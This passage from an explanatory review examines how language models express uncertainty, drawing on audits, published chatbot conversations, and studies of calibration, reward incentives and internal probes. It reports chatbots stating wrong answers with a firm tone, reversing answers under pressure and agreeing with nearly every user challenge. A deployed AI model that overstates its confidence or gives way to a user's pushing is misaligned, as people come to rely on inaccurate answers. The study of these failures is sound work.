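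Suppose a model's average internal confidence when it uses "probably" is 0.5 on trivia and 0.8 on science questions. Someone who had learned the word's meaning from the trivia answers would underestimate the model's confidence on science by 30 points. Liu and Cohan measured this kind of error by comparing a marker's average confidence in one set of answers with the model's internal confidence in new sentences containing the same marker. When the new sentences came from the same dataset, the average error was between 8 and 16 points, depending on the model. The error was larger for every model when they came from a different dataset, ranging from 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26.

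The order of the markers seemed more stable, though much of that stability came from one case, the absence of a hedge, which the researchers also counted as a marker. Most models had a rank correlation of about 0.7 or higher, where 1 means that a model's markers, sorted by internal confidence, fall in the same order on every dataset.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
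|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is fairly informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is much less so. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, and its size doesn't explain why.

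The markers also differed little in their average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean. With a mean of 0.7, for example, 20% would be a typical difference of only about 14 points. Some newer models' good results are therefore less impressive than they look, because the confidence behind a phrase is easy to predict when every phrase goes with nearly the same confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on a different dataset, at 12 points, but its markers also differed least from one another, and their order was the least stable of all the models' (0.32).

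A marker's meaning shifts partly because tasks differ in difficulty. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between the confidence behind a marker and accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. A model's "probably" accompanies steadier answers on subjects it handles well than on those it handles badly, so a reader has to know how well the model handles the subject to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan also found that markers associated with low confidence appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so a model's hedges, when it uses them, give some indication of whether its answer is correct.

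A version of the MetaFaith instruction moved the markers closer together in all four of the models it was tried on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the gain in faithfulness scores comes from hedging more rather than from matching each hedge to the model's uncertainty.

### Faithful wording around a wrong answer

Repeated answers reveal only the uncertainty that makes a model change its answer. A mistake that the model states firmly every time therefore counts as perfectly faithful. Outdated facts are a likely source of such mistakes. For example, a model might give an old benefit rate in every answer because the government raised the rate after the model's training data was collected. Adding "probably" would lower the model's faithfulness score, even though it would serve the reader better.

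Liu and colleagues found that a model can do better on one kind of calibration while doing worse on the other. For the four Tülu 3 models they tested, faithfulness tended to be higher on datasets where internal confidence was a worse guide to accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.58 between the faithfulness score and the expected calibration error. Most other models showed only a weak relationship. The researchers also tried Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method that has a model list facts and reflect on them before answering. The method is meant to bring confidence closer to accuracy, but it reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

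### A daily audit of public chatbots

These experiments use short questions from research datasets, usually through a programming interface. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a test closer to ordinary use. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff marked the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

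The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claims that circulate about the more sensitive civic subjects. These results belong in any account of firm but wrong chatbots, because a firm tone is appropriate when the answer is right.

The failures were mostly outdated or incomplete answers. On questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots presented the rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a rule applies in England but not in Scotland, a plain "yes" is right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland, and neither can tell from the wording that the answer depends on where they live. As with the full table for a puzzle with two solutions, the question leaves out a condition and the chatbot fills it in without mentioning it. Adding doubt,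 as in "probably yes", would not help much, because the answer would still be wrong for the reader in Scotland, who needs the missing condition.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. If a model had learned only the old rate, its firm wording may have accurately reflected its confidence in the answer.

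Precision can also make an answer seem certain. When asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out that this was the total up to 1 August, 14,526, minus the 2,316 arrivals in July, so it wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. Such an exact figure looks like an official statistic, and readers can't tell from the number that the chatbot calculated it.

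The audit's title refers to answers that changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Someone who asked only once would have seen just one of these years. Researchers use similar disagreement to estimate a model's internal uncertainty, but a public chatbot's answers can also change because of a web search or an update by the developer.

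Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that chatbots use the same confident tone whether their answers are correct, out of date or about something that has not happened yet. His remark is not a measure of discrimination, which would require rating the tone of correct and incorrect answers separately and comparing the ratings. The audit collected up to 1,540 answers per chatbot by repeating only 22 questions daily, all chosen by fact checkers. These answers are much better evidence of how consistent a chatbot is on those questions than of how often it is wrong in general.

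### Polish as a misleading sign

Forum AI, an American startup, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In a May 2026 statement, the company said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors.

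If so, apparent confidence would be worse than uninformative on those questions, with an AUROC below 0.5. But a simpler possible explanation is that a polished answer with many citations probably makes more claims than a plain one, so it has more chances to contain an error. Ruling this out would require comparing errors per claim. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model, and The Straits Times quotes Anthropic asking to see the underlying data.

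Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested language models on questions about public services and found that their answers varied greatly, with a "long tail" of unreliable ones. When the researchers gave the models example answers to follow, the replies became shorter and less accurate.

### Two published conversations

Audits count answers to fixed questions, but most of what the public sees is single conversations that someone found striking enough to publish. Like case reports in medicine, these establish that something happens and show in detail what it looks like. They don't show how often it happens, because people seldom publish conversations in which a chatbot was right. A single failure could come from a model that fails on half of such questions or on one in a thousand.

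*Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026), a note on the website of York University in Canada, reproduces a whole conversation with a paid version of ChatGPT from July 2026. The note concerns a simple argument: either there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; therefore there is something. Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

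When the user asked whether this argument was sound, ChatGPT said yes, provided that someone was actually putting it forward, and explained that both premises were true. When the user asked whether it was sure about the premises, it replied that their truth did not follow from the form of the argument alone. When the user insisted on a yes or a no, it answered "No". It defended this answer in its next reply, but in the following one it wrote that the "no" had been mistaken and the argument was sound. The user had supplied no new information between these replies.

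ChatGPT said both that the argument was sound and that it was not, and it gave a fluent explanation each time. At least one of the answers was wrong, whichever view of the philosophy is right.

ChatGPT was also too cautious at one point in the transcript. Early on, it wrote that the conclusion follows "provided P and Q are exact contradictories", where P and Q stand for "there is nothing" and "there is something", but it did not add that they are. When questioned, it described this as unnecessary hedging. One conversation can't show whether the hedge reflected any internal uncertainty.

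JSO counts three logical errors, and ChatGPT eventually agreed with that count. Its agreement is weak evidence, because it agreed with almost every challenge, including a doubtful one. It had written "something exists" as $\exists x\,(x = x)$, meaning that at least one thing is identical to itself. The user objected that this was a law of identity and not a statement that something exists, and ChatGPT replied "Correct". But the law of identity is $\forall x\,(x = x)$, meaning that everything is identical to itself. If nothing existed, that law would still be true, but ChatGPT's formula would be false. Elsewhere in the note, JSO makes the better objection that standard logic assumes at least one thing exists, so within it the formula is automatically true and gives no information about the world. Even so, ChatGPT's firm "Correct" may have been a worse mistake than its original formula.

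The other case again involves a logic grid. In Cruftbox's *AI vs. logic puzzles*, a blogger gave a puzzle from a book to several chatbots, using early-2025 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The task was to match each person's first name with a birthday, a career and a passport. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 all got it wrong, and the blogger reports that they presented their solutions as correct. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 on the blogger's own computer invented names, occupations and passport numbers.

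The blogger then told each chatbot that its answer was incorrect and asked it to try again, and all of them failed again. This was one puzzle and one prompt, and newer models do much better on puzzles of this kind. The prompt also asked for every person's details, so, like the benchmark forms, it encouraged the chatbots to fill in a full table.

Some answers had only a few wrong entries, which a reader could have found only by working through the clues. Gemini's table listed "Doctor" twice, an error visible without reading the clues.

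## Why training produces confident wording, and what models represent internally

Chatbots may sound confident either because they have no information about which of their answers are wrong, or because they have some but their wording doesn't reflect it. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, and suggests that the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes the problem worse. How this happens is less certain, partly because outside researchers can only examine the internals of models whose weights are public.

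### How a base model comes to state false facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident errors to next-word prediction. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

A base model learns to give each continuation roughly the probability that it has in the training text. If a person's birthday appears there often, as Einstein's does, the right date gets nearly all the probability. If it never appears, the model can do no better than spread the probability over about 365 dates. The software then picks one at random, and the resulting sentence looks just like one about Einstein's birthday. The model's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated while its text states a wild guess as fact.

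Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning a language model into a classifier. It labels a text valid if the model gives that text more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. They imagine testing it on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the mixture that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid texts and errors. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the classifier's threshold.

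For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones must then write many wrong dates, unless δ is large. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would look nothing like the training text. Next-word training works against a large δ, because it pushes the model to match that text.

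Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern behind them. The share of these facts that a base model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The exact bound subtracts terms that shrink as the training data grow. In the birthday example, for a model with δ = 0, the bound is about 18% with 100 million training examples and 8% with one million. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each fact has only one wording. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

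### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" instead of a random date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to rank models discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model gets its highest expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

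Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model answers every question, and the other abstains on those 40.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, right or wrong | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

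The last column follows a rule that Kalai and colleagues want to see in mainstream tests. The question states a confidence threshold *t*, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) On average, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points, one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, and one with a 20% chance loses 2.2.

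The same arithmetic applies to logic grids. If a benchmark marks each grid right or wrong as a whole, a grid with two blank cells scores zero, just like one with two wrong cells. A model that has narrowed the puzzle to two equally likely solutions scores half a point on average by choosing one, and zero by leaving blank the cells where they differ.

### From guessing to firm wording

This argument better explains why a model answers at all than why the answer sounds certain. A grader that looks only for the date gives "probably 30 September" the same mark as "30 September", so hedging doesn't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to signal uncertainty and say they focus on the decision of what to say. Right-or-wrong grading directly discourages hedged wording only where the rules penalize it, as when Puzzling-Bench marks a reply that wavers between two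 answers as wrong.

The fact that guessing maximises a score also doesn't show that models learned to guess for that reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for the public, says that evaluations lead to hallucinations through the incentives they set, rather than causing them directly. Some evidence fits this explanation. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the model abstain less often.

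The proposed penalty helps only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being correct when the true chance is 30% would still answer, and under the three-point penalty it would lose an average of 1.8 points per answer. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would respond correctly to a stated threshold.

Their framework also leaves out ambiguous questions. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The theory defines errors using only the question and the reply, so this doesn't count as one. It is therefore of little use for a puzzle with two solutions. It also treats a long biography with one false sentence as simply wrong.

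*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), restated the argument in *Nature*. They argue that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

### Models before and after assistant training

If next-word prediction produces calibrated probabilities and post-training rewards something else, post-training should make calibration worse. OpenAI's chart, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

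Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the cause was the training or the chat format, a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They tested six open-weight models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base version, the assistant version with the question as plain text, and the assistant version with the question in the chat format. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the four options and calculated the ECE over all four.

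| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, assistant, plain text | ECE, assistant in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
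| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, assistant training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The models answered more questions correctly but became less well calibrated, and most of the loss in calibration came from training.

The increase varied widely between models. Assistant training raised the ECE of Gemma 3 4B by 32 points but that of Llama 3.1 70B by only 2. Within each family, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one. Three families are only weak evidence of a trend with size, but they are a reason not to apply the 13-point average to much larger models.

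The researchers then prompted the models directly for a confidence level for each of the four options. The next table shows the average ECE across the six models.

| How the model gave its confidence | Base | Assistant, plain text | Assistant in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

These figures are higher than most in the earlier experiments partly because three of every four options are wrong. A model that gave 85% to every option would have an ECE of 0.60.

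Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the root cause of the miscalibration. This fits the numbers well for the probability of "True", but the percentages were already badly calibrated in the base models, and assistant training made them worse. Tian and colleagues recommended using stated percentages instead of chat models' poor token probabilities, but this comparison suggests that the same training harms the calibration of both.

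### The model's answer or the user's

The chat format also indicates whether the user or the model wrote an answer. To test whether this affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a candidate answer, either in the user's turn or in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it. They then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

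| How the model gave its confidence | Six open models, confidence | Six open models, ECE | GPT-5.2, confidence | GPT-5.2, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

With phrases, the models were more confident in their own answers than in the user's, by margins ranging from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B. This may be surprising, since chatbots often defer to users. The researchers call the result an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it.

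On MMLU, the model's "own" answers included options it would never have chosen, because the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, one after another. The request for a percentage also seems to have changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may explain part of the effect. But the gap also appeared on open-ended questions, where it added 6 to 18 points to the ECE on average, depending on the dataset and how the model gave its confidence.

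Their remedy is to present the model's answer as part of the user's message before asking for a confidence figure. A user could do much the same by pasting the answer into a new chat without saying where it came from. The remedy reduces the error, but the models remain overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. Depending on how the model gave its confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers attributed to the model, and between 135% and 243% for those attributed to the user.

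When most of the answers on a test are wrong, anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence in every answer will improve its ECE. The fall in ECE therefore doesn't show that re-attribution helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. One encouraging sign is that models gave close to 0% confidence to a group of wrong answers when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own.

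### Reward models and human preferences

Training on human preferences offers a more direct explanation of firm wording. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The chatbot then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that these reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

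Even a small bias toward firm wording in the reward would be enough to train a chatbot to stop hedging. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 1 point and adds 0.1 for firm wording. Dropping "probably" then gains 0.1 on every answer, right or wrong, so training favors dropping it everywhere. Adding a calibration term to the reward is meant to remove this incentive.

Reward models learn from people's choices, so human raters may share their bias toward firm replies. But a reward model could also acquire this bias from raters who cared only about accuracy. If the firm replies they saw were more often correct, the model could learn to treat firmness as a sign of correctness, even in wrong answers. The human judges' preferences in the MetaFaith study do not settle this, because both sets of replies they compared came from prompts that asked for hedging.

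Other explanations concern the range of answers rather than their tone. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which training shifts probability to the preferred answer from alternatives that might be right. Zhu and colleagues (2023) point to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Comparing base models with finished assistants can't separate these causes, because it measures the combined effect of everything the developers did in between.

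### Reading and changing a model's internal state

At every position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each of the model's dozens of layers adds to the numbers in this list, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something, such as whether an answer will be right, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers fit the probe on some questions and test it on others. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

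Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. Researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is running. If the stated confidence rises when they add it and falls when they subtract it, the direction influences what the model writes.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in small models

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used both techniques on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In separate prompts, they asked the models to give only an answer, to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it, and to give both an answer and a rating.

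Researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers and taking the share that were right. A probe predicted that share from the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. The activations therefore contained useful information about how likely the model was to succeed, even though nobody had asked it for a confidence figure.

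Another probe predicted the percentage that the model would state. To compare the two, the researchers calculated the cosine between their weight vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, −1 that they are opposite, and 0 that they are at right angles. In this Qwen model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy, but that its stated confidence is not based on that information.

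Directions at right angles can still carry related information. The axes of a height and weight chart are perpendicular, but taller people tend to weigh more. The researchers therefore also checked ten-dimensional sets of directions. Removing the accuracy directions left 96–99% of the probe's power to predict stated confidence. But the strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, so the sets are somewhat related even though they are nearly orthogonal.

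Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions became partly opposed when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. For this comparison, they computed the directions differently, from the difference between average activations for high and low values. The cosine between the directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated itself and fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they describe taking activations from the end of the prompt, so the reversal can't come from reasoning that the model had already written. The result also doesn't show that a model should avoid rating itself after solving a problem, an order that helped in *Beyond Calibration*.

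### Steering the stated percentage

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the same questions with 11 different framings, most of which told the model to be more or less cautious. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from the average behind ratings above 75%. Comparing ratings of the same question kept its difficulty and topic constant. They then averaged the differences over all questions and added the result to the activations **h** as the model wrote its rating:

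$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the rescaled steering vector, and α sets how strongly to push and in which direction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% at α = −0.75 and 86% at α = +0.75. Vectors from MATH also changed ratings on general-knowledge questions, though only slightly in Qwen. Vectors from base models also worked on their assistant versions, so post-training had evidently not removed this direction. At α = −0.75, the average rating of Llama's assistant version fell from 88% to 11%.

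The researchers used this to correct the ratings, taking the accuracy probe's prediction for each question as the target. If the probe predicted a 40% chance of success, the program looked up and applied the value of α that produced an average rating of 40%. The model solved the problem in a separate run, so steering did not interfere with its reasoning. The table gives the ECE on MATH in percentage points.

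| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these figures. The gain is still large, but most of the useful information comes from the probe. Steering mainly makes the model write the probe's estimate itself, and a program could instead show that estimate to the reader directly.

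The probe also uses activations from before the model answers, so it estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. It can't show which of two different answers to believe.

### When a model forms its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when someone asks for it. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia and had the model rate answers it had already given.

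The prompt contained the question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating, chosen from ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations control the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence before it reached the request.

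Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25 of 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma wrote its rating, worked best in layers 30–35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also put the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between cases of similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the effect did not come just from disrupting the model's activations.

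To trace how information from the answer reaches the confidence rating, the researchers blocked some token positions from drawing on others. With a short prompt, blocking the final token from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. The researchers conclude that Gemma gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when it writes the rating. They call this the dominant route, but not the only one. In another test, they replaced the answer's activations with averages, which pushed confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer recovered only 24% of the lost confidence.

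The prompt introduced the answer as one that the model had "previously provided", which might suggest that a review was coming. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Gemma forms a judgement before it reaches the request for a rating, but less direct evidence that it does so in every ordinary conversation.

The stored signal also contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. Even with this extra information, the ratings were no better than the average token probability at predicting errors (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

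### Where the two accounts fit and where they differ

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe a failure to use the information the model has available. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Miao and Ungar asked the model for a forecast before it answered, and Kumaran and colleagues asked it to rate a finished answer. Gemma's activations predicted its later confidence rating only weakly just before it answered, but predicted it well afterward. Changing the activations from just before the answer did not affect the rating.

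Both results suggest that a model's stated confidence comes from a signal that is partly separate from the one that produces the answer. They differ on how closely that confidence signal is related to correctness. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that the two are related. Measuring the angle between the accuracy and confidence directions after the answer, in the same model, would test this more directly.

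A model can evaluate its answer and still fail to detect that it is wrong. The stored signal may mostly measure how well an answer fits the question, which would explain why Kim and Kang's models rated plausible wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. A wrong table that breaks only one clue might also rate as a good fit.

### What may change in frontier models

These methods require access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their main chatbots. Miao and Ungar warn that their findings may not hold for models with more than 8 billion parameters, because larger models may represent accuracy and confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, which suggests that stored confidence is not limited to one model family, but does not show how much a frontier model relies on it.

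Kumaran and colleagues got partly different results when they repeated most of their tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Swapping activations at the line break still changed its ratings, but replacing those activations with an average did not disrupt the ratings as it had in Gemma. Information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, especially near the end, and the model could apparently retrieve it from there.

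All of these internal experiments concern confidence ratings that researchers asked for. Kumaran and colleagues found no words such as "maybe" or "probably" in Gemma's short trivia answers, although its later ratings ranged from low to high. The wording of the answers therefore gave readers no sign of the internal signal that Gemma could use when asked for a rating.

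## What confident answers do to the people who read them

A model's internal doubt doesn't help readers unless it appears in the text. Researchers have studied how people decide whether to believe a model's answer by changing the wording of answers, by giving or refusing people access to an AI system, and by showing people decisions with no accompanying text. Only the experiments on wording isolate the effect of a confident style.

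### How well readers judge ordinary explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared a model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, with readers' estimates of whether its answers were right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to judge the answers themselves, so they had to go by the explanation.

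In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the models' default explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether their answers were right, but readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right. Readers would probably overestimate a chatbot's accuracy less on easier questions.

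### Longer answers and hedged answers

The other 179 participants saw answers in nine versions. Each answer expressed one of three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

Readers gave lower estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct with each step down in the certainty it expressed. The Bayes factor for each step was over 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none. Longer explanations raised the estimates but didn't help readers spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

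The instruction to sound unsure also changed the arguments in the models' explanations. In the unsure answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible. Readers of such explanations may have reacted to the poor argument as well as to the hedging.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "I'm pretty sure" (52%) and "I'm fairly sure" (68%) may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between certainty and doubt is far too large for that.

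Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording follows its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched, such as those for an "I am not sure" answer in which the model had low confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Participants in the multiple-choice groups also had to choose an answer themselves, but matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they did not have a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

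### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from replies that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

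One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.
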